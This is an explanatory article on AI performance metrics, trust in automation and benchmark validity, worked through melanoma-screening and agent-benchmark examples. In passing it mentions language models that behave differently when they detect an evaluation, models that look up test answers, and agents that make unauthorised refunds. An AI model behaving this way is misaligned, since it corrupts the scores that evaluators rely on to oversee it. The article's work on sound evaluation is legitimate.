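# Performance metrics for AI systems and the trust placed in them

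## Performance metrics, test sets and the meaning of trustworthiness

A performance metric is a rule that the evaluator sets in advance for turning an AI system's outputs on a set of test cases into a number. The best known is accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct. Developers publish these scores when they release a system, and hospitals and companies compare them before buying one. Most of them want to know whether they can depend on the system for a particular job, and the score is often the strongest evidence they have.

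Two bodies of research, developed largely separately, are relevant to the step from a system's score to trust in the system. Research on measurement covers how to build a test and what its result means. Research on trust in machines began well before today's AI. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the 1980s, when researchers found that users of computer-based decision aids followed plainly wrong advice. Some operators of control systems had the opposite problem and trusted their systems too little, which contributed to accidents.

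### Scoring a system on ten cases

Suppose a clinic is considering a program that flags photographs of moles it classes as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. To test the program, the clinic collects ten photographs, called the test set, and gets a biopsy result for each mole from a pathologist who examines the tissue under a microscope. These results are the ground truth, meaning the answers the clinic treats as correct when it scores the program, though pathologists can also be wrong.

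Three of the ten moles are melanomas. The program flags two of them and misses the third, and it also flags one of the seven harmless moles. So it is right about two melanomas and six harmless moles:

accuracy = correct outputs / all outputs = (2 + 6) / 10 = 80%

One of the two errors would send a patient home with an untreated cancer, while the other would lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Accuracy counts each as one error in ten, but two other metrics, precision and recall, distinguish between them. This is one reason to choose the metric before anyone looks at the outputs, since an evaluator who chooses afterwards can pick whichever makes the program look best.

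"Accuracy" most commonly means the proportion of correct outputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses this narrower meaning when it writes about benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare AI models. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines accuracy more broadly, as closeness to the true values or to values that people accept as true, and says that measures of accuracy should also cover how people and the system perform together.

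A test set must contain only cases that the developers kept out of training. Training adjusts a program until its outputs on the training cases agree with the known answers, so a high score on those cases doesn't show that the program can handle new ones. In the extreme case, a program could store the ten photographs with their biopsy results and score 100% on them, yet be unable to classify an eleventh mole.

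Developers train large language models on so much text that leaks are hard to rule out. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that training on a benchmark's contents, or merely on its format, can raise a model's score above what it would reach on unseen material. Models can also take other shortcuts, such as searching for the answers online during the test. The guide recommends keeping questions or answers private and cutting off internet access where the task does not need it. The trade outlet PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that NIST has launched a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets.

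### Trust between people and trust in machines

Much of the current work on trust in AI goes back to *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper on why one person in an organisation trusts another. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions, expecting them to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. On this definition, people who cooperate when they have nothing to lose are not trusting anyone. Trust also differs from predictability. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves.

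On this account, a person's trustworthiness depends on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so a first-rate analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person who trusts them finds acceptable. A person can lack any one of these and still have the others. Mayer and colleagues imagine a mentor who has great ability and known integrity but no attachment to a junior employee. If told of the employee's mistakes, the mentor might use the information to benefit the company at the employee's expense. A kind mentor without ability could do just as much damage by telling the wrong people.

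Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from acting on it. A supervisor who trusts an employee takes on risk only when handing over an important account. In their model, people act if their trust is greater than the risk they perceive in the situation. Some people also trust more readily than others before they have any information, a trait that Mayer and colleagues call the propensity to trust.

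None of this clearly applies to a program. Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for parties whom people perceive as acting with their own will. They write that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. A mole classifier seems more like the weather than like a colleague, and philosophers still dispute whether "trust" is the right word for relying on it.

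In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, the University of Iowa engineers Lee and See argued that people respond to technology socially and that their feelings about a machine affect whether they use it. They therefore defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This is now the most common definition in research on trust in AI, according to *To Trust or Distrust AI* by Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025).

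Lee and See replace ability, integrity and benevolence with performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how dependably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it for that. An accuracy score is direct evidence only of performance. Someone may infer from a good score that the algorithm is sound, but that inference may be wrong. Lee and See also cite work suggesting that trust is more volatile when it has a single basis. If so, trust based on a score alone should be easily shaken.

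Lee and See are mainly concerned with whether trust matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. In one of their cases, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capabilities and leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call a good match "calibration", but in machine learning that word means the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, so "appropriate trust" is the safer term.

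Trust can match capability on average without reflecting differences between systems, functions or conditions. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates more capable systems from less capable ones, and specificity, which is how closely it follows particular functions and changing conditions. A doctor's trust has poor resolution if she trusts a program with 70% accuracy almost as much as one with 95%. Her trust lacks specificity if she trusts the mole program equally on sharp and blurred photographs even though it does worse on the blurred ones.

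Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. Part of the problem already appears in Lee and See, whose diagram labels a single axis both "capability" and "trustworthiness", even though they count process and purpose, which go beyond capability, among the grounds for trust.

### Actual and perceived trustworthiness

Trustworthiness means the properties of a system that would justify relying on it. People could easily match their trust to these properties if they could observe them, but *Towards Warranted Trust* (Schlicker and Langer, 2021) assumes that nobody can do so directly. In its model, a system has an actual trustworthiness, which people judge from cues, and their judgement is called perceived trustworthiness.

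The idea comes from research on how people judge each other's character. People can't see directly that a stranger is extraverted, but they infer it from cues such as colourful clothes and a lot of talking. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025), a fuller statement of the model, lists cues for AI systems that include reported accuracy, the look of the interface, a certificate, the maker's logo and a colleague's opinion.

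A cue leads to a sound judgement only if it is relevant and available, and only if the person notices it and interprets it properly. An accuracy figure from a good test is a relevant cue. It does no good if the maker withholds it or puts it behind a link that no one opens. Nor does it help a doctor who takes 80% accuracy to mean that four out of five flagged moles are cancers. (In the ten-mole trial it was two out of three.)

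Cues about a system's trustworthiness also pass through several people before they reach its user. A developer may measure accuracy, precision and recall but report only accuracy to a certification body. The body then issues a label, which a hospital manager treats as a reason to buy the system. Each of them has judged the system by their own standards, which the doctor who uses it may not share.

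Schlicker and colleagues treat even actual trustworthiness as relative to what a person needs. If people will trust a system only if it does better than they would alone, a novice might be right to accept 85% accuracy, while an expert should hold out for 95%. Similarly, suppose two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both require 90% accuracy in recognising melanoma. A system that reaches 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin meets that standard only for the first patient. The figures are illustrative, but they show that anyone asking Mayer and colleagues' old question, "trust them to do what?", also has to ask for whom.

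The clinic example shows how reliability, trustworthiness, perceived trustworthiness, trust and reliance differ. Suppose the mole program is reliable, meaning that it consistently sorts photographs correctly under the conditions its maker intended. If the maker secretly sells the patients' photographs, the program is still reliable but not trustworthy. Dr Adler has read the test report and perceives the program as trustworthy, but she doesn't trust it, because she dislikes leaving decisions to machines and is unwilling to depend on it. Dr Brandt trusts it as he trusts any device the hospital buys, without having judged whether this one is trustworthy. He doesn't rely on it, however, because reliance means acting on the output, and clinic rules oblige him to send every mole for biopsy whatever the output is. Dr Costa relies on the program without trusting it, acting on its output despite doubts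 because sixty patients are waiting.

If the maker now quietly stops selling photographs, the program may become trustworthy without any of the three doctors changing their mind. NIST makes reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness, so by its account an unreliable system cannot be trustworthy.

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often trust untrustworthy models, and that no model is so trustworthy that everyone will trust it. Lee and See explain the gap between trust and reliance with a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as time, effort and circumstances allow.

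### The inferences between a score and trust

A doctor who trusts the program because it is reported to be 80% accurate has made at least six inferences, probably without noticing most of them.

1. The metric captures the task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to define the ability they mean to measure and then to check that the test measures it, a property known as construct validity. If the clinic's real aim is to miss no cancers, a program can gain accuracy by raising fewer false alarms and get no closer to that aim.
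2. The test cases represent real use. The ten photographs may have come from a specialist's camera, while the clinic's nurses will use their phones.
3. The score is precise. With ten cases, one more error would have brought 80% down to 70%. How much this matters depends on the question, because, as NIST notes, an accuracy figure may describe performance on one fixed set of items or serve as an estimate for the larger population of similar items. The clinic needs the estimate.
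4. The system behaves in use as it did in the test. Even with well-chosen cases, conditions can change after the test. Language models pose a further problem, since their behaviour may shift when something in the input suggests that an evaluation is going on.
5. That behaviour justifies reliance. An accuracy of 80% might be worth having where there is no dermatologist and unacceptable where there is a good one. And no accuracy figure would have revealed the sale of the photographs.
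6. People read the score correctly. The doctor who confuses the share of correct outputs with the share of flagged moles that are cancers goes wrong here, even if everything before this point was sound.

Each of these can fail while the others hold, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, testing on ten thousand photographs from the wrong camera would give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Failures can also offset each other. A doctor who habitually discounts every published figure may end up trusting an overrated program about as much as she should, but only by luck, and the same habit will mislead her about the next program if its test was fair.

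## Stating the task and choosing the metric

Before choosing a metric, an evaluator needs a written statement of who will use the system, on which cases, for which decision, and what would follow from each kind of error. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) shows how much the intended uses of products that "detect skin cancer" can differ. DermaSensor helps clinicians decide whether to refer patients aged 40 and over to a dermatologist. SkinVision is a phone app for adults without medical training, and its maker says that it does not diagnose anything. DERM, from Skin Analytics, analyses a magnified photograph of a mole or other skin lesion, and regulators allow it to clear patients without a doctor checking. A clinician may still suspect a cancer that DermaSensor misses, but if DERM misses a melanoma when working alone, the patient is sent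 home with no doctor having checked the result.

In January 2026 NIST released a preliminary draft of voluntary guidance for evaluating language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2). It starts at the same point, with the evaluator defining an objective before looking for a benchmark that meets it. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends that evaluators document how they intend to use the results, what the benchmark measures, and whether it measures this directly or through a proxy. A medical exam, for example, is only a proxy for advising patients well.

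Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that claims about a system should depend on who acts on its output. According to the comment, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, may be good enough at 90% accuracy when a person checks its work but inadequate when nobody does.

NIST took comments on the initial draft until 31 March 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. NAAIMES, the international network whose guide warns about leaked benchmarks, still linked to the initial draft in July. NIST's two newer drafts are separate documents. One, from August, covers evaluations tailored to a particular application. The other, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced in November, covers how much AI increases what people can do.

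### Screening 10,000 people for melanoma

Suppose a health service invites adults to have one mole each photographed. If a program flags the photograph, the person sees a dermatologist. Everyone else goes home, and no doctor looks at their photograph. A miss leaves a cancer untreated, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment and perhaps a biopsy.

Of the 10,000 people who come, 20 have melanoma. That is a base rate of 0.2%, far below the three in ten of the clinic's small trial. System A flags nobody. It is right about all 9,980 healthy people and wrong about the other 20, so its accuracy is 99.8%. System B finds 18 of the 20 melanomas and wrongly flags 500 healthy people. Its results fall into four groups:

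| | Melanoma | No melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 true positives (TP) | 500 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 2 false negatives (FN) | 9,480 true negatives (TN) |

System B's accuracy is (18 + 9,480) / 10,000, or 95.0%. The program that does nothing scores almost five percentage points higher. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that fraud detection has the same problem, because most people do not commit fraud.

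Other metrics combine the four counts differently, and each leaves something out.

| Metric | Formula | System A | System B | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 99.8% | 95.0% | Failure on a rare condition |
| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 90% | False alarms: flagging everybody scores 100% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 3.5% | Misses: a single flag, if correct, scores 100% |
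| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 95.0% | Misses: flagging nobody scores 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 50% | 92.5% | How many false alarms come with each real case |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0% | 6.7% | Whether misses or false alarms pull the score down |

A precision of 3.5% means that about 29 people see a dermatologist for every melanoma found. Precision is this low largely because of the base rate. If three in ten people had melanoma, as in the clinic's trial, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 88.5%. A maker who tests on a collection rich in cancers can therefore report a much higher precision than a screening service would get.

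Balanced accuracy corrects for the rarity of melanoma by averaging the accuracy for sick people and the accuracy for healthy people. System A scores 50%, the same as random guessing. But the 500 false alarms lower the score by only 2.5 percentage points, since they are just 5% of the healthy group.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. It excludes true negatives, so the 9,980 healthy people System A identifies correctly do not count toward its score.

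All of these need a yes or no for each mole. Many programs produce a score instead, say from 0 to 100, and someone chooses the cut-off above which the program flags. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole:

AUROC = (pairs in which the melanoma scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

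With 20 melanomas and 9,980 harmless moles, there are 199,600 pairs of one melanoma and one harmless mole. A program that gives every mole the same score has an area under the ROC curve of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an area of 1.

A high AUROC can mislead when the condition is rare. If 499 harmless moles, 5% of all the harmless ones, score above every melanoma and the rest score below, the AUROC is 0.95. Yet any cut-off low enough to catch a single melanoma also flags those 499 harmless moles. AUROC also doesn't measure performance at the specific cut-off the health service will use.

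### What a real "99.8% accuracy" measured

The same figure appeared in news about a real product when Associated Press' *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025) reported on the European approval of DERM. The company's announcement, Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, claimed "a 99.8% accuracy rate in ruling out cancer", against 98.9% for dermatologists. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues open their paper with this claim and warn that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could reach a similar accuracy in the general population.

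Both advertised percentages match the negative predictive values in NHS England's report, not accuracy in the usual sense. Negative predictive value is the share of lesions cleared by the program or the doctor that were in fact not melanoma. An earlier notice, Skin Analytics' *AI Shown to Outperform Human Experts for Skin Cancer Detection*, used the correct name.

NHS England's data came from 33,693 lesions that DERM assessed between April 2022 and January 2024. DERM correctly marked 776 lesions as melanoma and missed 59 melanomas. It wrongly marked 5,973 other lesions as melanoma and correctly ruled out melanoma in the remaining 26,885.

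negative predictive value = TN / (TN + FN) = 26,885 / 26,944 = 99.8%

The same counts give DERM a plain accuracy of 82.1%, a precision of 11.5% and a recall of 92.9%. A program that cleared every lesion would have been 97.5% accurate, 15 points higher than DERM's accuracy.

That doesn't make DERM a bad product. NHS England wanted a tool to discharge patients with harmless lesions so that dermatologists had more time for the rest. The obvious risk is sending home someone with melanoma, which the negative predictive value measures. The 59 misses overstate that risk somewhat, because DERM had labelled 19 of them as some other suspicious condition, and those patients would have seen a dermatologist anyway.

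But the negative predictive value also depends on the base rate. Melanomas made up 2.5% of these lesions, so clearing every lesion would have scored 97.5%. System A in the screening example has the same negative predictive value as DERM, 99.8%, without examining any photographs. Counting the melanomas among cleared lesions makes the difference easier to see. DERM's cleared lesions included about 2 melanomas per thousand, compared with 25 per thousand if every lesion had been cleared.

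For dermatologists the figure was about 11 per thousand. To make the comparison fair, NHS England used studies in which melanoma was about as common as among DERM's patients. Only two studies qualified, with a total of 1,714 lesions, so the comparison with dermatologists is the weaker part of the evidence.

The company's wording also stretched the claim from melanoma to cancer. Other skin cancers are common, and a program can miss those too. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, covers a skin-lesion system in the same European device class as DERM. It reports 99.9% for melanoma and 99.5% for all skin cancers, or one versus five wrongly cleared lesions per thousand.

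### Putting a price on each error

An evaluator who thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm can build that into the metric. Let one miss count as much as U false alarms, and add up the errors:

total cost = U × misses + false alarms

If a missed melanoma does as much harm as U unnecessary referrals, the total harm is 20U for System A and 2U + 500 for System B. System B is better when 18U is greater than 500, or when U is above about 28. Anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is worse than 28 unnecessary referrals, as most people probably do, should prefer System B.

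Accuracy sets U at 1. Balanced accuracy also sets a value for U, though few people who report it will have calculated it. One miss lowers recall by 1/20, while one false alarm lowers specificity by 1/9,980, so a miss counts as much as 499 false alarms. If melanoma were ten times as common, a miss would count as much as 49. The weight therefore depends on the proportion of sick people in the test set, not on the harm done to patients.

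The F-score has a version with an adjustable weight, β:

F-score = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β² × FN + FP)

Setting β² equal to U can rank systems differently from weighting their errors by U directly. Suppose the health service has settled on U = 40, and a System C finds only 10 of the 20 melanomas but raises just 20 false alarms. The weighted errors total 40 × 10 + 20 = 420 for System C and 40 × 2 + 500 = 580 for System B, so System C is better. With β² = 40, however, the F-score is higher for System B (56%) than for System C (49%). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out more generally that β affects the balance between precision and recall in a non-linear way, so even an evaluator who knows how much recall should matter will struggle to choose the right β. An auditor who sees only the final score will find it even harder to work out the judgement behind it.

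Some people would object to using U at all, because it assumes a common scale for weighing a patient's death against appointments and biopsies. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that this assumption is ethically controversial. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no such scale exists. On this view, asking how many needless biopsies equal one death is a badly formed question, and answering "28" only makes it look like a calculation. The harms also fall on different people, and the 500 who get a false alarm do not agree to it in exchange for the 18 who may be saved.

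Choosing whether to install System B doesn't show that the health service has an exchange rate it would apply everywhere. The usual reply is that the service has to choose anyway, and that it acts as if U were above 28 if it installs the system and below 28 if it refuses. But it could have other reasons for its choice, such as a duty to look for treatable cancers or a limit on the number of dermatologists. The calculation does give a threshold, which is useful because people who could never agree on a value for U may still all agree that it is above 28, and then they don't need an exact figure.

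Another approach is to set separate requirements, such as a recall of at least 90% and then as few false alarms as possible. This keeps both numbers visible, and nobody has to state how many false alarms finding one melanoma is worth. But under this rule, any number of extra false alarms would be acceptable to find one more melanoma when recall is 85%, and not even one would be when it is 90%. Few people believe that the value of finding a melanoma changes so abruptly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues similarly conclude that whoever sets the thresholds still has to choose between errors. Separate requirements still seem better when people disagree about U, because a patient or a regulator can at least see the requirements and argue about them.

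### From the problem to the metric

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), a guide to testing image analysis software, turns this kind of reasoning into a procedure. The evaluator first decides what kind of output the task needs, such as one label for the whole image, the position of each object, or an outline traced pixel by pixel. They then record the problem's features in a "problem fingerprint", including whether some errors are worse than others, whether one class is much rarer, and whether the test set has the same base rate as the population of interest. Finally, they use decision trees to find metrics that suit these features and to check the pitfalls of those metrics.

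Applied to the screening example, the reasoning might run as follows:

- The task needs one label per photograph, so the four outcomes are available and metrics for outlines are irrelevant.
- Melanoma is rare and is the class that matters, which rules out accuracy as the main metric. Recall and precision for melanoma are better candidates.
- A miss is much worse than a false alarm. If the health service can agree on U, or at least on a range, the total cost belongs in the report.
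- If the test set contains more melanomas than the screened population, its precision and negative predictive value will not carry over. The evaluator can measure recall and specificity on the test set and work out the other two for a base rate of 0.2%.
- If nobody has chosen a cut-off yet, AUROC can help to compare programs. Recall at the largest number of referrals that the dermatologists can handle would be more useful to the service.
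- If doctors will see a percentage instead of a flag, the evaluator also needs a calibration metric.

The same steps lead to a different metric if the task changes. For DERM, the decision was whether to discharge a patient, so NHS England chose the negative predictive value. The reasons for choosing a metric are always worth writing down, and the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to justify the metrics they use.

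### Scoring free text and agents

A mole classifier has two possible outputs, which are easy to check against a biopsy. If the program instead writes a paragraph of advice for the patient, someone has to decide whether each paragraph is correct before anyone can compute a metric.

The simplest method is exact match, which counts an output as correct only if it is identical to a reference answer. This works well for multiple-choice questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of a company that compares models, uses a text pattern to pick out the chosen letter. With free text, exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently. If the reference answer is "refer within two weeks", then "refer within 14 days" counts as wrong. Searching for a keyword is also unreliable, since "this is not melanoma" contains the word "melanoma". *Measuring what Matters*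 (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, recommends measuring the phenomenon of interest "and only the phenomenon", but an exact-match score for medical advice partly measures whether the model used the expected words.

Agents need a different test because they are judged on what they did. A benchmark can check the final state of a simulated world, such as whether the right flight is now in the booking database. But an agent that does nothing can pass when the correct final state is an unchanged database. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in a benchmark.

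Scores based only on the final state also omit what the agent did along the way and how severe a failure was. The Princeton researchers point out that a result in the wrong format and a deleted production database both count as one failed task. They therefore had a language model read full records of agents' actions in a customer service benchmark. It looked for breaches of set rules, such as unauthorised changes, quoted the evidence and rated the severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

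Most free text can be graded either by human raters or by another model. Human raters can recognise a good answer even when its wording is unfamiliar, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. Models are cheap enough to grade every output, and NAAIMES notes that automated grading often uses them. Artificial Analysis uses a model to check whether a free-text answer is equivalent to the reference answer.

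To find out whether a rating depends on who gives it, evaluators have several raters score the same outputs and measure how far they agree. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading for much the same reason as accuracy. Suppose two dermatologists each read 100 paragraphs of advice and each accept 90. They both accept 82 of them and both reject 2, so they agree on 84%. But two people who each accepted 90% at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

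kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The two dermatologists' kappa was 0.11, so they agreed on which advice was bad only slightly more than expected by chance.

Cohen's kappa is only for two fixed raters who both score every item. Fleiss' kappa is for three or more raters, who may differ from item to item as long as each item gets the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha also allows missing ratings and can take into account the size of a disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, while ordinary kappa treats both the same.

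Many evaluations skip this step. Caban surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. He picked the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the field. To check his coding, he had three language models code the same papers. The four raters agreed well on which papers lacked a statistic, with an alpha of 0.83. They agreed less on whether a paper's statistic was missing, incomplete or wrong for its design, and their estimates of the share of papers with any of these problems ranged from 61% to 84%.

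Convention partly determines how much agreement is enough. On one popular scale, any kappa above 0.61 counts as "substantial", but the scale comes from behavioural research with human raters, and Caban sees no reason to apply it to AI models that grade. He proposes an alpha of at least 0.80 where a score determines whether a system goes into use.

Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Caban gives the example of an agent that talks to simulated customers. If the simulation imitates some groups of speakers badly, every rater may give the same score to the same unrealistic conversation. In one study he cites, agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Models from the same company may also miss the same errors, so Caban recommends a panel of graders from different model families.

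Comparing a model's grades with those of human experts is a better test, but a single agreement figure can still hide the errors that matter. Suppose doctors reject 10 of 100 paragraphs as dangerous, and a grading model rejects 4 of those 10 and passes the other 96 paragraphs. Agreement is 94% and kappa is 0.55, which is "moderate" on the popular scale. But the model's recall for dangerous advice is only 40%, so the systems it grades will look safer than they are.

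## Building a test set that represents the task

The screening example assumed that System B finds 90% of melanomas and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Before installing the program, a real health service would have to estimate both rates from a much smaller set of photographs. The reliability of those estimates depends mostly on where the photographs came from and who labelled them.

### Defining the population and sampling from it

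The evaluator first writes down which cases the test set should represent. In this example, they are the moles of adults who accept the invitation, photographed by a nurse with a phone. If the evaluator removes every blurred photograph, the score will not reflect how the system performs on the blurred photographs that nurses take in practice.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues treat the choice of representative data as partly a value judgement. Suppose few people with dark skin now accept the invitation, and the health service hopes to change that. A test set that mirrors current patients will contain few of the people the service hopes to reach, so someone has to decide which population the test set should represent.

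Random sampling works well when the condition is common. At a base rate of 0.2%, a random sample of 1,000 people contains two melanomas on average, and with two, recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The service would need to sample about 50,000 people to get 100 melanomas. Collecting melanomas from hospital records and adding a sample of harmless moles is much cheaper.

That raises the base rate in the test set, and precision rises with it:

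precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

| Share of cases with melanoma | System B's precision (90% recall, 5% false alarms) |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.5% |
| 2% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 94.7% |

A maker who tests System B on equal numbers of melanomas and harmless moles can truthfully report a precision of about 95%. The evaluator should instead calculate precision using the real base rate, along with the measured recall and false alarm rate.

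This correction works only if the two rates are the same in the screening programme as in the test set. Melanomas in hospital records may be larger and more obvious than those found by screening, because a patient or doctor had already noticed them. Recall will then look too high, and no formula will fix it. Taking the two groups from different places is also risky. If the melanomas were photographed with a hospital camera and the harmless moles with nurses' phones, a program can score very well by recognising the camera.

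Tests of AI agents have a similar problem when a language model plays the customer. Caban cites a study that compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions. Tests that used them underestimated the agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

### Splitting the data and keeping groups large enough

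If the test and training photographs come from the same collection, the evaluator has to divide it by person rather than by photograph. Suppose the collection holds five photographs of each mole, and a developer assigns each photograph to training with a probability of 80%. For any photograph in the test set, the chance that none of the other four photographs of the same mole went into training is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Nearly every mole in the test set would then also appear in the training set, labeled with its diagnosis.

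The data should be divided by patient rather than by mole, because one person's moles share the same skin and often the same lighting. If the service plans to install the program in new clinics, it should also keep all data from some clinics out of training.

An overall score can also hide the program's failure on one group. Suppose the test set has 95 melanomas on light skin and 5 on dark skin, and the program finds 89 of the first group and 1 of the second. Its overall recall is 90%, but its recall on dark skin is 20%. That 20% is a very rough estimate, since finding one more melanoma on dark skin would have doubled it.

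The evaluator can deliberately collect more melanomas on dark skin, say 100, score each group separately, and weight the groups by their real shares when calculating the overall figure. But each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Two skin types, three age bands and two kinds of phone make twelve groups, which would require 1,200 melanomas at 100 per group, so someone has to choose in advance which groups matter most. Makers of high-risk systems have a reason to do so under the EU's AI Act because, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, their documentation must state accuracy for relevant groups as well as overall.

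### Labelling the cases and checking the labels

Doctors do not normally biopsy moles that look harmless. If the evaluator uses biopsies alone as ground truth, the test set will leave out most harmless moles and any melanoma that nobody suspected. The evaluator can instead follow every patient for a year or more and count a mole as harmless if no cancer appears there, but this is slow and gives weaker evidence than a biopsy.

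When a condition is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort the measured result. If labellers wrongly mark one harmless mole in 500 as a melanoma, the 9,980 healthy people in the screening example will add about 20 false melanomas to the 20 real ones. A perfect program would flag only the real ones, so its measured recall would be 50%.

The evaluator should therefore have more than one expert label each case independently and should check the rare class most carefully. The evaluator should also examine the cases that good systems get wrong, since the answer key may be wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes such a check for agents. Two language models received the full record of each failed run, the rules the agent had to follow and the answer key. They were to attribute a failure to the test only if the agent had neither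 broken a rule nor ignored what the customer wanted, and a flaw in the task best explained the failure.

Examining failed runs finds only the errors that lower scores. If the answer key accepts a wrong answer, the run counts as a pass, so the evaluator should also check some of the passes.

### Checking construct validity

A test can have a good sample and correct labels but still measure the wrong thing. Caban describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity.

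To check content validity, an evaluator compares the test with the full range of the ability it is meant to measure. A melanoma test that includes no melanomas under fingernails leaves out part of the task. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities of concern under the AI Act. Models' tendency to make things up accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, while no question covered evading human oversight or self-replication. Even if a model led on all of these benchmarks, evaluators still wouldn't know whether it could do either.

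Criterion validity is how well test scores agree with an outcome measured outside the test. The health service could check whether programs with higher recall on the test miss fewer cancers that are then diagnosed in the following year. This is probably the most convincing evidence, but it's the hardest to get before a system is in use.

The remaining evidence comes from comparing scores. Programs that do well on one melanoma test should also do well on another (convergent evidence), and their scores should not correlate with something irrelevant (discriminant evidence). An evaluator who suspects that a program is relying on which hospital camera took the photograph can cover the mole in every photograph and run the test again. If the program still separates melanomas from harmless moles, it is using something other than the mole.

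Running a program that has no ability at the task is also a good way to check the test. We know roughly what it should score, so if it scores much higher, the test is flawed.

### What audits of popular tests found

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, failed that check. Its agents talk to simulated customers and change bookings or orders in a database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) is the source of the 38% of airline tasks that an agent passed by doing nothing, for instance when a customer wanted a refund that the rules forbid. An agent that simply printed all the data passed 40%, because some tasks also require a particular piece of text. On the retail tasks, doing nothing earned only 6%.

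Some capable models scored lower than the silent agent. On 50 of the airline tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported 54% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 20% for its o3. Customers could still be better off with GPT-5 than with a silent agent, which fails everyone who needs a booking changed. A single score combines those customers with the ones whose requests an agent should refuse.

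*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also reports that an earlier audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions. The old scores are therefore a poor guide to performance on the sound tasks. GPT-5 scored 30%, or 15 passes out of 50. Its score on the 26 sound tasks could be anywhere from zero, if all 15 passes were on faulty tasks, to 58%, if none were.

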